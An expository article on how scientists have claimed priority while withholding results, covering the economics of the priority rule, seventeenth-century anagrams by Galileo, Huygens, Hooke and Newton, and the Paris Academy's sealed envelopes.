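# Claiming scientific priority without disclosing results

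## Why credit depends on publication, and what a sealed claim must prove

In science, priority is recognition as the first to make a discovery. Scientists normally get it by publishing. A journal prints the result with a date, and other researchers read it, check it and from then on credit the discoverer. Since the seventeenth century, some researchers have sought priority without disclosing their results. They have scrambled the results into anagrams, left sealed envelopes with academies and, more recently, published short cryptographic strings computed from documents they keep to themselves. Each of these is a sealed claim, a record that fixes a result and a date while the result stays hidden.

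### The priority rule

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of scientific credit in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957). Owners of land or patents can exclude others from their property, but scientists who publish a result give up that power, and the only property they keep is their colleagues' recognition that they produced it. Merton had already argued in 1942 that free communication of discoveries was one of the norms of science and that secrecy was its antithesis, as Vermeir and Margócsy recount in *States of Secrecy* (2012).

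Under what Merton and later writers call the priority rule, credit goes to whoever discloses a finding first. The rule lies behind Newton's quarrel with Leibniz over calculus. It also explains Darwin's distress when Alfred Wallace sent him a manuscript strikingly similar to his own unpublished book, an example cited by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

The rule can be harsh on people who had a result but told only a few others. In the 1840s John Couch Adams in Cambridge and Urbain Le Verrier in Paris each calculated where an unseen planet, later named Neptune, had to be. Le Verrier published his result, while Adams told only the Astronomer Royal and several people in Cambridge. Biagioli's *From ciphers to confidentiality* (2012) quotes the French physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot, who told Adams that the discovery belonged to the man who had proclaimed it, "while you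 reserved the secret to yourself". David Brewster, a Scottish physicist, replied on Adams's behalf that courts in patent cases had held that an inventor who told two people had published the invention, and Adams had told more than two.

*Toward a new economics of science* (Dasgupta and David, 1994) tries to explain why science rewards disclosure, and *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1996) sets out the argument at length. Any number of people can use a theorem or a measurement at the same time without using it up, so society does best when everyone has it free of charge. But researchers who have to give their work away cannot live by selling it, so public bodies pay for it. Those bodies cannot see how hard anyone is working, and they cannot reliably infer it from results, because a poor result may come from laziness or bad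 luck, and a good one from luck alone. If they paid for effort, researchers could slack and still claim to have tried. So funders reward results, which they can recognise only once the researcher has shown them to somebody. They have little reason to pay the second finder, since society gains nothing from acquiring the same knowledge twice. Scientists therefore race to be first, and collect the prize by disclosing. Most of them also draw a fixed salary, which, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Toward a new economics of science*, balances the risk that a pure race would put on them.

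Barba Navaretti and colleagues name two benefits that the community gets in return for rewarding disclosure. A disclosed result reaches people who can use it, who may not be the people who found it. Other researchers also examine it, so the results that survive contain fewer errors. Much of the difficulty with sealed claims arises because someone who seals a result and asks for priority is asking for the reward without providing either benefit.

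The same economists would probably not count the sealed result as part of science, at least while it stays sealed. They separate science from technology by what people do with their findings, regardless of the subject or who funds the work. By their definition, a publicly funded military laboratory that keeps its findings secret is part of technology.

In practice, scientists are reluctant to disclose partial results because a rival might use them to reach the more important result first, as Barba Navaretti and colleagues acknowledge. This caution seems to have grown. In a survey cited by Vermeir and Margócsy, 50% of scientists in 1966 felt safe discussing their ongoing work with others, compared with 26% in 1998. But being beaten to a result is less damaging than the theory suggests. Stein (2021) found that beaten teams in structural biology lose some of the credit, but by no means all of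 it.

This reasoning depends on society gaining when a result spreads. That assumption fails for a hazardous finding, one whose publication could help someone cause serious harm, because anyone can freely use a published result, including a person who wants to poison a reservoir. The career incentives, however, stay the same. The Scientist's *Two Steps Toward Establishing Priority of Discovery* points out that a discovery kept private does nothing for its finder's reputation. A cautious researcher therefore harms her own prospects. If two groups reach the same dangerous result and one of them hesitates, the other takes the credit. To the extent that posts and grants follow credit, a field that uses the priority rule will tend to promote the people who hesitate less.

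### Five tests

Cryptographers explain the basic idea of a sealed claim with a safe, and Biagioli borrows the picture. Alice writes something on a sheet of paper, locks it in a safe, gives the safe to Bob and keeps the key. Bob cannot read the paper without the key. This is called hiding, which means that nobody can read the result from the sealed claim before Alice opens it. Alice cannot swap the paper, because Bob has the safe. The claim is therefore also binding, since the claimant cannot later open it to a different result. Alice opens the claim by sending Bob the key so that he can read the paper. In general, opening means revealing the hidden content so that others can check it against the sealed claim.

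That is enough for a bet between Alice and Bob. To claim priority, Alice must also convince people who never saw the safe. She has to show them when she locked it, that the paper inside is hers, and that what she wrote on it is true. Together with hiding and binding, these are the five tests a sealed claim must pass.

The evidence for the date, a timestamp, has to come from someone other than the claimant, but that person need not understand the result. Biagioli observes that people who received anagrams in the seventeenth century acted as time-stampers without needing to be competent in the subject. When an author printed the anagram, the printed copy provided the evidence. A timestamp establishes only that the record existed by a certain day, not that nobody else had the result earlier.

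Authorship needs more proof than a signature, which shows who sealed the result but not who found it. An assistant who copied the laboratory notebook could also seal and sign its contents.

Sealing a claim does nothing to show that it is true. The sealed text may be mistaken, or it may be only a guess. A claimant can seal a conjecture before finishing the observations, wait until a competitor announces the same thing, and then open the seal and demand priority. Biagioli considers this possibility for Galileo's anagram on the phases of Venus and says it would have been, in a sense, well-hidden plagiarism. Even honest claimants face suspicion. Paul David, writing in the National Academies' *The Role of Scientific and Technical Data and Information* (2003), remarks that people trust results less when the methods behind them stay secret, and regard them more as magical performances than as contributions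 to reliable knowledge.

David also points out in the same passage that knowing something can be done is an important step toward finding out how. A claimant who tells people what kind of result is sealed may therefore give it away, even if nobody can break the seal.

A claim can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. In an invented example, a chemist believes she has found a catalyst that makes a controlled poison in a single step. She types an unsigned page about it and sends it by courier in a sealed envelope to a notary, who stamps the date on the envelope and locks it away. Three years later, a rival announces that palladium catalyzes the reaction, and the chemist asks the notary to open the envelope in front of witnesses. The date is sound, and the seal is intact, so nobody has read the page. But she wrote only that "a metal of the platinum group" will work. There are six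 such metals, and she could have claimed victory whichever one the rival had named. Nothing on the page or in the notary's register connects it with her. The page also contains no data, and she had run the reaction only once, so what she took for the product may have been contamination. A prize committee might still believe her, but it would have to rely on her word.

### Three motives for sealing

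How much each test matters depends on why the claimant wants a seal. Some claimants only want time to perfect a discovery before publishing it. Early modern natural philosophers used ciphers mainly for this reason, according to *Scientific Challenges and Encryption of Discoveries in the 17th Century Rational Mechanics*, from the British Society for the History of Mathematics (BSHM). A fairly simple device is enough for this purpose, provided that it dates the claim and binds the claimant. The secret has to last for months or a few years, and proof that the result is true can wait until the claimant opens the seal, when they plan to disclose everything anyway. The main danger is waiting too long to unseal or unscramble the claim. Biagioli reports an understanding that authors who did so effectively gave up their priority.

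Other claimants have finished the work but fear the people who will handle it. The threats Biagioli lists include direct competitors, journal editors and referees who may appropriate what they read in a manuscript, and patent clerks who may leak an invention or claim it themselves. He argues that behaviour that looks like secretiveness, or like an attempt to squeeze money out of knowledge, is often a protective response to these risks. These claimants need a seal that hides the result from the registrar as well as from rivals, so they cannot use an office that must read a result to register it unless they trust its readers. They still want to publish. As Vermeir and Margócsy summarise Biagioli's view, researchers on the border of universities and industry do not necessarily seek complete secrecy, but want to control the order in which knowledge becomes public.

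The researcher who fears harm to the public may never want to publish. The result has to stay hidden from almost everyone for as long as it is dangerous, which could be longer than her career. A claimant who wanted time or feared theft can settle matters by opening the claim, but opening hers would release the dangerous result. An envelope or an anagram, however well it binds and hides, therefore leaves her no safe way to show that the result is true. Possible alternatives include a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, and a custodian, a person or body that holds the withheld material and decides who may see it.

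The history of science is less helpful on this motive than on the other two. Vermeir and Margócsy complain that historians too often treat secrecy simply as a way to protect intellectual property for economic or military advantage. A chemist who withholds a recipe for poison because she is afraid of it still wants to keep her job, but she isn't seeking either of those advantages.

### The moment at which priority can slip away

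Biagioli argues that every procedure for establishing priority contains "an unavoidable moment of instability", in which a discoverer can lose priority through the process meant to secure it. A claimant who wants a timestamp has to send something to someone else, because until then there is no independent evidence that the claim exists, but the recipient may be able to exploit what she sends. Sending an anagram to more people makes the date harder to dispute, but also makes it more likely that one of them will crack the cipher. Biagioli is reluctant to call that person a plagiarist in the usual sense, since the recipient never asked for the cipher and could take it as a challenge and a sign of distrust.

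Biagioli draws his evidence from anagrams, sealed notes, patents and journals, and part of his argument looks weaker for newer devices. A hash commitment is a short string computed from a document and a random number. Its author can publish it with practically no chance that a reader will recover the document, which largely removes the need to choose between having many witnesses and keeping the secret safe. The rest of the argument holds up better. Research takes time, and Biagioli notes that even instant electronic publication cannot shorten the period in which a claim is still being developed and word of it can get out. Sealing the claim afterward does not protect anything that leaked during that period. A claimant with a hazardous finding is exposed again much later, when a rival publishes and she has to decide how much she must reveal to be believed.

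Someone who wants credit for a result and means to keep it back has to act in roughly this order:

1. Seal the result, in words specific enough to bind her to one finding, with her name in the record and a date from somebody else.
2. Show that the hidden result is true, to the public or to a few checkers, without giving it away.
3. Place the dangerous material with a custodian who can outlast her interest in it.
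4. Announce that the claim exists, and say little enough that the announcement does not point rivals to the answer.
5. Decide, when a rival publishes or is about to, whether to open the claim and how far.
6. Persuade the people who award posts, grants and prizes to count it, although they have not received the disclosure that priority normally pays for.

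## Hiding a discovery in an anagram, 1610 to 1676

For much of the seventeenth century, a scholar needed only pen and paper to claim a discovery without revealing it. He wrote the discovery as a short sentence, usually in Latin, then shuffled its letters or sorted them alphabetically. He sent the resulting string to people whose testimony others would trust, or printed it in a book, and kept the sentence secret. When he later published the sentence, anyone who had the string could check whether both contained the same number of each letter.

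In February 1669, the Dutch astronomer and mathematician Christiaan Huygens sent the Royal Society in London an anagram in its simplest form, a table of letter counts. It listed five a's, two b's, two c's and so on, for a total of 41 letters. *Oeuvres complètes. Tome VI. Correspondance 1666-1669* gives the solution as *Lens e duabus composita hyperbolicam aemulatur*, "a lens composed of two imitates a hyperbolic one". A shuffled string contains no more information than such a table, because the order of its letters means nothing and a checker ignores it. Most of the weaknesses of anagrams arise because they commit their authors only to the number of times each letter occurs.

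According to BSHM, Roger Bacon hid findings he thought dangerous, such as a recipe for gunpowder, in anagrams in the thirteenth century, and he expected educated readers to work them out. Galileo and his successors later used anagrams to establish the dates of their discoveries so that they could claim priority.

### Galileo on Saturn and Venus

In July 1610 Galileo saw what he took to be a small companion on each side of Saturn. The next month he sent Johannes Kepler and others this string:

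*smaismrmilmepoetaleumibunenugttauiras*

MathPages' *Galileo's Anagrams and the Moons of Mars* recounts that Galileo gave the solution on 13 November, reportedly because the Emperor wanted to know it. The solution was *Altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi*, "I have observed the highest planet three-formed", which referred to Saturn, the most distant planet then known. Galileo's original letter does not survive. Biagioli notes in *From ciphers to confidentiality* that historians know the string only from the copy Kepler printed, so the evidence for Galileo's date now depends on Kepler's accuracy.

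On 11 December Galileo sent out a second anagram, itself a Latin sentence, *Haec immatura a me iam frustra leguntur o.y.* Rutgers University's *Galileo Galilei's Anagram* translates it as "These are at present too young to be read by me". The o and y were leftover letters. On 1 January 1611 he revealed the solution, *Cynthiae figuras aemulatur mater amorum*, "the mother of love imitates the shapes of Cynthia", meaning that Venus goes through phases like the Moon. In Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun and should always look like a crescent. If it sometimes looks nearly full, it must pass behind the Sun.

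### How well the letters hid the result

Someone who tries to solve an anagram by brute force has to go through its distinct orderings. For a string of n letters in which the different letters occur n₁, n₂, n₃ ... times, their number is

n! / (n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × ...)

Galileo's Saturn anagram has 37 letters: one occurs five times, four occur four times, two occur three times, three occur twice, and the rest occur once. They can be arranged in 37! / (5! × 4!⁴ × 3!² × 2!³), or about 1.2 × 10³³, distinct orders. The numerator counts the arrangements if every letter were different, and the denominator removes the duplicates, since exchanging two identical letters changes nothing. A computer listing a billion orderings per second would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ years to list them all.

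Short anagrams are much easier to solve. Robert Hooke, an experimenter at the Royal Society, printed a list of discoveries at the end of *A Description of Helioscopes*, a book dated 1676 that came out in October 1675. He gave four of them as anagrams. One, headed "The true theory of elasticity or Springness", was *ceiiinosssttuu*. He later revealed the solution as *ut tensio sic vis*, "as the extension, so the force", which is now called Hooke's law. The string has 14 letters and 14! / (3! × 3! × 2! × 2!) = 605,404,800 orderings. A computer can list them all in about ten minutes at a million a second, and a program with a Latin dictionary can discard nearly all of them.

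Even without computers, Hooke's contemporaries could test a guess at an anagram by writing it as a sentence and counting its letters. In October 1690 Huygens sent the German mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz his solution to the shape of a hanging chain, encrypted mostly as the first letters of words. Leibniz, who had solved the problem himself, deciphered it immediately, as BSHM describes. Huygens had intended this, since he wanted to prove to Leibniz that he too had the answer. For a claimant who feared being overtaken, however, this was a risk, because the rival closest to the result was best placed to test a guess. Modern hash commitments mix in a random number to prevent such tests.

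Sending an anagram to more witnesses gave stronger evidence of its date but increased the risk that someone would solve it. When Huygens hid his discovery of Saturn's moon Titan in an anagram in 1655, he told the Oxford mathematician John Wallis that he was sending it to many other distinguished men at the same time (letter in Huygens's *Oeuvres complètes. Tome I. Correspondance 1638-1656*). If each recipient had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of solving it, the risk that at least one would succeed would be about 10% with ten recipients and about 63% with a hundred. Hooke printed his anagram, which gave the strongest evidence of its date but exposed it to the most potential solvers.

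### Why the letters did not bind the claimant

Kepler tried to solve Galileo's anagram about Saturn. Earlier in 1610 he had conjectured in print that Mars has two moons, reasoning that the Earth has one and Jupiter four. After much effort he rearranged Galileo's letters into *Salve umbistineum geminatum Martia proles*, roughly "Hail, double knob, children of Mars", and concluded that Galileo had found the moons Kepler had predicted.

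Kepler's sentence uses exactly the letters in Galileo's string if u and v count as the same letter, as they did in the Latin of the time. MathPages and The Irish Times' *Discovering methods to cleverly conceal* both report that it is off by one letter. The Irish Times misspells the second word as *umbisteneum*, which changes an i to an e and creates a mismatch.

| | a | b | e | g | i | l | m | n | o | p | r | s | t | u/v | Total |
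|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The string Galileo sent | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 37 |
| *Altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi* | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 37 |
| *Salve umbistineum geminatum Martia proles* | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 37 |

A judge could not have told from the letters alone which discovery Galileo meant. If another astronomer had announced two moons of Mars in October 1610, a dishonest Galileo could have published Kepler's sentence as the solution and claimed to have found the moons that summer. The anagram therefore did not bind him to one discovery. Kepler had misread the anagram, but Mars does have two moons, which Asaph Hall found in 1877. The two companions Galileo reported beside Saturn were actually the ends of a ring.

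A sensible judge could reject Kepler's sentence as strange Latin and prefer Galileo's, but this test would not always leave a single solution. The Venus anagram consists of two intelligible sentences, both composed by Galileo from the same 35 letters, apart from the spare o and y. His poetic style left further room for interpretation, because the sentence is about astronomy only if "the mother of love" means Venus and "Cynthia" means the Moon. Biagioli observes that Huygens and Hooke wrote more descriptive sentences, which at least reduced this room for interpretation.

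A longer anagram is harder to solve because its letters have more orderings, but more of those orderings make sense, so it commits its author less firmly to one reading. If only one ordering in 10³⁰ of Galileo's string were passable Latin, he could still have claimed to have written any of about 1,200 sentences. At the same rate, Hooke's 14 letters would almost certainly have no second reading, but a computer can list all their orderings.

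Wallis exploited this looseness more or less as a joke. After receiving the Titan riddle, he sent Huygens an anagram that he said contained an astronomical discovery made in England. It was only a well-chosen collection of letters. When Huygens revealed his solution, Wallis arranged his own letters to announce the same moon. He later explained that he had wanted to protect any claim by his colleagues Christopher Wren and Paul Neile, who had seen Titan without realising that it was a moon. In a letter in Huygens's *Oeuvres complètes. Tome II. Correspondance 1657-1659*, Wallis assured Huygens that it had been a game and that only a few friends knew. For more than two years, Huygens could not tell from the letters that the English discovery was invented.

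In 1668 Wallis called for an international standard, so that nobody could read a cipher in a sense its author had not intended. BSHM reports that Huygens had already suggested rules. An anagram should have no more than sixty letters, in English or Latin, and the author could divide it into two or three lines or into separate sections. Separate sections help because letters cannot move between them. The sixty-letter limit helps very little, since Galileo's string is well below it and Kepler still found a second reading.

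Copying errors also made anagrams harder to check. Huygens had to send Leibniz a corrected version of his 1690 cipher because of a slip of the pen, and *From ciphers to confidentiality* prints Hooke's elasticity anagram with one u missing, which leaves 13 letters for a sentence of 14. Rejecting every mismatch would penalize honest claimants for such errors, but allowing a letter or two of difference would let an anagram fit even more sentences.

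### Sealing a guess before the work is done

Even an anagram with only one possible reading could conceal a guess.

Galileo's Venus anagram comes close to this. According to Rutgers University, Venus looked nearly full in October 1610 and half-lit in December, when he sent the anagram. Its crescent had only begun to emerge by New Year's Day, when he revealed the solution. The hidden sentence therefore covered a phase he had not yet seen. If a rival had announced the whole cycle in mid-December, Galileo could have committed the hidden plagiarism that Biagioli imagines. In his favour, he had already seen the nearly full Venus that Ptolemy's system ruled out, but the anagram could not prove it. Anyone who believed that Venus circles the Sun could have predicted the phases and encoded the same sentence without a telescope.

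Huygens's work on Saturn's ring is a clearer case, because his letters record his doubts. In March 1656 he published a pamphlet announcing Titan and added a second anagram, the 62 letters of *Annulo cingitur, tenui, plano, nusquam cohaerente, ad eclipticam inclinato*, which describes a thin, flat ring that nowhere touches the planet and is inclined to the ecliptic, the Sun's apparent path across the sky. He was not yet certain of this, according to *Huygens’ discovery of a ring around Saturn*, a history page from the Dutch academy of sciences (KNAW). The ring was then edge-on and invisible. He expected Saturn's "arms" to return by the end of April, but they did not. Later that year he admitted in a letter that the year's observations fit his hypothesis less exactly than he had thought. The arms reappeared in October, and he went on working and explained the anagram in print in 1659.

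The anagram still gave Huygens evidence that he had not copied his theory of Saturn. It had been in print since March 1656. In August of that year the French mathematician Gilles de Roberval sent him a theory in which vapours rising from Saturn's equator formed a band around it. Two years later, before he had heard what Huygens's theory was, Roberval suggested that Huygens had taken it from him. He dropped the charge when he learned that Huygens proposed a solid ring, so nobody had to rely on the anagram's date.

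Huygens had guessed correctly, but if he had been wrong, he could have kept the solution to himself. This is a serious defect for anyone judging priority, although cs4fn, a computer science magazine, considers it an advantage that astronomers can reveal the anagrams that turn out right and ignore the others. A claimant can record ten incompatible guesses as anagrams, wait for somebody else to do the work, and reveal the one that matches. To assess a revealed anagram, a judge has to know how many others the claimant has kept secret. Huygens deposited fourteen at the Royal Society in 1669, according to the Society's *Discoveries in anagrams*. Hooke never published the solution to his anagram about arches, though others eventually gave it as a sentence stating that a rigid arch stands in the shape of a hanging chain turned upside down. The method would have allowed both men to hedge between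 guesses, though neither necessarily did.

A precise claim is harder to guess before making the discovery, but it is more likely to need correcting later. Huygens's anagram about Titan decoded to *Saturno luna sua circunducitur diebus sexdecim horis quatuor*, which gives the moon a period of sixteen days and four hours. He had sealed the claim so that he could keep observing, and he did, according to KNAW's *Huygens and Titan, Saturn's moon* (2012). When he sent Wallis the solution in 1656, he added that the four hours should be removed.

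### The spring watch and the calculus

The anagram worked best when its author revealed the solution quickly. On 30 January 1675 Huygens sent Henry Oldenburg, the secretary of the Royal Society, an anagram describing a watch regulated by a spiral spring. Its solution was *Axis circuli mobilis affixus in centro volutae ferreae*, "the axis of the moving circle fixed in the centre of an iron spiral". Oldenburg showed the letters to friends and replied on 12 February that they were eager to see the invention at work. Huygens sent a description on 20 February, three weeks after the anagram, and the *Journal des Sçavans* in Paris published his account five days later. The solution identified the part that made the watch new, and a watchmaker could soon test the rest.

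Huygens's anagram did not prevent a quarrel, and like any timestamp, it could not show whether somebody else had the watch earlier. Hooke attached his own anagrams to *Helioscopes* during a dispute with Huygens. According to BSHM, printing them let him bypass the Royal Society's register, which he had come to distrust.

Isaac Newton's anagram was even less use in a dispute. In 1676 he wrote a letter about his mathematical methods for Oldenburg to pass on to Leibniz, and asked Oldenburg not to print it. Oldenburg forwarded it on 2 May 1677. Newton wrote that he could not go on to explain his method then and had preferred to conceal it as *6accdae13eff7i3l9n4o4qrr4s8t12ux*. The numbers are letter counts, so the string begins with six a's, two c's and a d. The "ae" is a single joined letter. The solution is *Data aequatione quotcunque fluentes quantitates involvente, fluxiones invenire; et vice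 versa*. Fluents were Newton's name for changing quantities, and fluxions for their rates of change. The sentence therefore sets the task of finding fluxions from an equation between fluents, and the reverse task of finding fluents from fluxions.

The sentence has nine t's but the string has eight, an error that The Irish Times attributes to Newton. Most readers have accepted the solution anyway, which is reasonable, but they are trusting Newton's word about his own string.

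A bigger difficulty is that the sentence only names a problem and its reverse and states that Newton could solve both. It contains no rule, notation or worked example. Leibniz published his calculus in 1684, and a bitter dispute followed over whether he had found it himself or taken it from Newton. The anagram supports the claim that Newton was working on the subject by 1676. It is not evidence that Leibniz copied him, because Leibniz could not read it. If anything, it helps Leibniz's defence, since it shows that Newton withheld the foundation of the method from him.

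The Irish Times argues that Newton would have done better to write openly, because the letter went through an intermediary who could have confirmed its contents. That seems right for establishing priority, since a dated letter explaining the method would have shown what Newton knew and what Leibniz had received. But it would also have given the method to his most capable rival, which Newton was trying to avoid.

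A longer anagram would not have solved the problem either. Arbesman's *Timestamping Science and Magical Text* quotes another string from Newton's correspondence, with about 270 letters. That is long enough to outline a method, but so many letters can also be rearranged into a vast number of other messages.

### The end of the practice

Mathematicians continued to hide results in ciphers for a short time after Newton's letter. In 1691 Jacob Bernoulli announced that he had found the curve of a bent elastic beam, and he hid its main property in a cipher that replaced each letter with another, cycling through three shifts of the alphabet. This commits the author to one reading more firmly than an anagram does, because the letters stay in order. The 23-letter Latin alphabet Bernoulli used allows only 23³, or 12,167, combinations of three shifts, so it is very unlikely that two of them would produce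 meaningful text. But Bernoulli or his printer got three letters wrong. Nobody solved the cipher, and he gave the key in 1694, almost three years after the date he had promised.

BSHM counts the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler among those who still used ciphers in the eighteenth century, but his examples have little to do with priority. One that he sent to a friend in 1744 went unsolved until 1953, when a historian found that it contained a passage from Julius Caesar. In a preliminary search, Biagioli found no eighteenth-century cipher used to claim a discovery.

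Brewster, Adams's defender in the Neptune dispute, reached the same view in 1847. He believed that scholars had seldom, if ever, used the anagram in his own century or the one before, and that they must have seen its disadvantages long ago. He argued that many discoveries would not fit into any reasonable number of letters, and that one letter too many or too few could change or destroy the meaning, "throwing discord among a mob of letters" and causing the quarrel the anagram was supposed to prevent. Newton's missing t supports his point about miscounted letters, and the amount Newton left out supports his point about length. A claimant who wanted to seal a whole method needed several pages, which he could leave with an academy in a sealed note, as the Royal Society had allowed since 1668.

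## Leaving a sealed document with an academy or registry

The claimant seals his pages and leaves them with an institution that records the date and keeps the packet shut. Unlike an anagram, a sealed note can't be solved by rearranging letters. Its author also can't change its meaning later, which Wallis did with his riddle. But the claimant has to trust the people who keep the packet.

The Royal Society began accepting sealed notes in February 1668, according to *From ciphers to confidentiality*. A few days earlier its secretary, Oldenburg, had told the chemist Robert Boyle how Fellows should deposit items. The Society catalogues his message as *Letter, from Henry Oldenburg to Robert Boyle, dated at London*. The letter is dated 28 January 1667 because the English year then began in March.

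Huygens still used anagrams for his deposits of 1669. Unlike a sealed document, which a secretary could open and read, an anagram hid its contents from anyone who could not solve it. Biagioli suggests that Huygens may have doubted the Society's impartiality because of earlier priority disputes with its members.

The practice lasted much longer in Paris, where the Academy of Sciences still accepts sealed envelopes (*plis cachetés*). Edgardo Carosella and Pierre Buser, who have both chaired the Academy's commission on the envelopes, recount their history in the magazine Pour la Science (2013). One of the Academy's first duties was to examine machines. It approved 377 between 1666 and 1735, and each approval gave the inventor an exclusive right to exploit the machine. Inventors who were still building their machines needed protection sooner. One inventor begins his envelope by saying he fears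 that the workman making his machines will divulge the design.

The Academy counts its deposits from 1735, though sealed packets appear in its minutes as early as 1697. Since 1844, French law has prevented inventors from using a sealed packet in place of a patent, which leaves scientific credit as the main reason to deposit one.

### The rules in Paris

Under the Académie des sciences' *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), sealed envelopes serve "to give a certain date to the discoveries they are supposed to contain", without publication (Article 66). The Academy accepts envelopes without reading their contents. A deposit "does not confer the legal prerogatives of a patent" and cannot replace one (Article 67). Depositors can have their envelopes opened or returned (Article 68). After at least a hundred years, the Academy opens those that remain and may destroy whatever it sees fit.

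The depositor writes her name and address on a packet no larger than 38 by 25 by 1.5 centimetres. She doesn't have to seal it with wax, but the Academy refuses adhesive tape. She can leave off the title, which helps if the subject alone would give rivals a clue. She puts the packet in a second envelope with a letter asking the Academy to accept it. The secretariat writes the date of acceptance and a serial number on the packet, in a special register and on the receipt it sends her.

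The depositor needs this receipt to get the packet back or have it opened. If she withdraws the packet, the Academy returns it unopened and records the date. If she wants it opened, she must wait two years after the deposit. A commission then opens and reads the document, consults outside experts if it wishes, and sends her its decision. The opened document stays in the archives.

The two-year wait is a serious handicap when others are working on the same problem. If a competitor publishes six months after a researcher deposits her packet, the Academy will not open it for another eighteen months. Until then, the receipt proves only that she deposited something. She could withdraw the packet and have a notary open it, but a sceptic might ask whether anyone had tampered with it before it reached the notary.

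When a depositor dies, the heirs may ask for the packet to be opened but cannot withdraw it. The mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin died in 1940, and his brother authorised the opening of his packet in 2000. All living co-authors must sign any request, and if some have died, the survivors can ask for an opening only together with the heirs.

The register also makes it harder to hedge between guesses than with anagrams. The Academy accepts only two envelopes a year from any author and records each one, including those later withdrawn, so a judge with access to the register could count them. A depositor could put ten incompatible guesses in one packet, but the commission that opened it would see all ten. He could still spread his guesses among several institutions. The French academies of medicine and pharmacy have copied the system, according to The Connexion's *France's sealed scientific secrets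 are unlocked 100 years after submission*. The engineers' society IESF (2021) has its own version, but accepts no liability if it loses or destroys a packet.

The hundred-year rule is less suitable for a hazardous finding. In 1860 the Academy claimed the right to open old envelopes, but it left many of them sealed. It created the commission to open them in 1976, at the urging of Paul Germain, one of its two permanent secretaries. The commission decides whether a newly opened packet is of interest, may appoint experts to assess it, and can recommend publishing it with a commentary. Archivists now open packets three times a year and have almost cleared the backlog.

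The rules make no exception for dangerous contents. A chemist who deposits a recipe for a poison can withdraw it while she is alive. After her death nobody can withdraw it, and her heirs can have it opened before the hundred years are up. The Academy may destroy the recipe, but someone would have to read it first to know that it was dangerous. The archive also holds a sealed flask from 1760 whose contents nobody has identified. It was still unopened when Pour la Science published a photograph of it in 2013.

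The rules also don't let a depositor release the contents only to people she chooses. In 1885 the physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey deposited methods for training soldiers to shoot at moving targets, and intended only the French army to benefit. But Pour la Science lists his envelope among those that survived because nobody had asked to open them, so the army probably learned nothing from it.

### An insurance policy that few depositors claim

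Between 1735 and 1983 the Academy received more than 16,000 envelopes, about six a year until 1830 and about 95 a year after that. The average fell to 74 a year between 1983 and 1991, and to about 48 a year between 1991 and 2013. Depositors asked the Academy to open or return only a small fraction of the envelopes.

Biagioli calls the sealed note an "insurance policy" that its owner hoped never to use. People who received a cipher expected its author to reveal the solution eventually, but nobody expected a depositor to reveal what was in an envelope. The depositor could publish in the usual way and forget about the envelope unless somebody challenged the claim. Pour la Science similarly explains that Antoine Lavoisier, Claude Bernard, Henri Becquerel and Henri Poincaré left envelopes unopened because no rival had come forward.

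In January and July 1857, Édouard-Léon Scott de Martinville deposited two sealed envelopes describing his unfinished work on a machine that recorded the voice as a visible trace. Three years later, when he realised that others were working in the same field, he had the envelopes opened and published their contents. According to The Connexion, this won him recognition as the first inventor of such a machine.

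Many other packets probably went unclaimed because they contained nothing worth claiming. Established scientists sometimes deposited preliminary or doubtful results, and usually lost interest in the envelope once later work had confirmed or refuted those results. In the nineteenth century, when the phylloxera insect was destroying French vineyards, many depositors sent in remedies. At most one proposed the remedy that worked, grafting French vines onto resistant American plants.

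The commission found much the same in envelopes on organic chemistry from the end of that century. Many contained a fundamental error, and others described methods that were possible but already out of date. In a few rare cases the method was sound and somebody else discovered it just after the deposit, so the depositor apparently had it first. By the time the commission read these envelopes, the processes had long been in the public domain, and only historians cared who had been first. Most envelopes never faced a challenge, so the low number of requests does not show how well they protect a good claim.

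The system's users have also changed. The people who deposited some 7,000 envelopes between 1760 and 1960 included about 800 members of the Academy, 1,500 engineers, 1,400 doctors, and 1,360 professors and researchers. Julien Pomart, a senior official in the Academy's archives, told The Connexion that almost all deposits now come from people outside universities and research institutions.

Since about the 1960s, some depositors have sent long theories that ignore or reject established science. They usually ask the Academy to open their packets several years later, hoping to gain recognition without going through a journal. Pour la Science reports that they never get it. The Academy amended its rules because of these packets. Depositing an idea does not persuade scientists to take it seriously, so a researcher who never publishes cannot count on a deposit to earn her credit.

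### What an opened envelope can prove

The earliest cases come from mathematics, where a reader can check a solution as soon as the author reveals it. In 1696 Johann Bernoulli challenged mathematicians to find the path along which a body falls from one point to a lower one in the least time. The Marquis de l'Hospital, a French mathematician, gave the Academy's secretary a sealed packet on 16 March 1697, then opened it on 13 April and read out his solution. The packet showed that he had the solution four weeks earlier, but not whether he had found it without help.

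Johann used the same device against his brother Jacob, who had responded to the first challenge with the isoperimetric problems. These ask, for example, which curve of a given length encloses the largest area. On 1 February 1701 Johann sent the Academy his solutions in a sealed packet and asked it to keep the packet closed until Jacob's solutions had appeared. This prevented Jacob from copying Johann's work, but it also prevented Johann from changing his answer after seeing Jacob's, which left him committed to an incorrect solution.

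Pasteur deposited his last envelope too late, after another team had published. In 1865 he had begun to study pébrine, a disease that was devastating silkworms in the south of France. An Austrian team published work on the disease on 15 July 1869, and Pasteur learned of it on 20 July. He hurriedly wrote a point-by-point refutation, with photographs taken through a microscope, and deposited it on 26 July "to avoid any debate about priority". The envelope stayed sealed until February 1988. A book published in 1870 reached the same conclusions, and no dispute with the Austrians followed.

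The date on the packet proves that Pasteur held these views six days after he read the Austrian paper, but not that he held any of them before. Pour la Science concludes that he did not have priority and probably wanted to get as close to it as he could. His packet might have helped against a third person who published the same refutation in August. He would have needed something dated before 15 July to claim priority over the Austrians, such as an earlier envelope or a laboratory notebook that someone else had signed.

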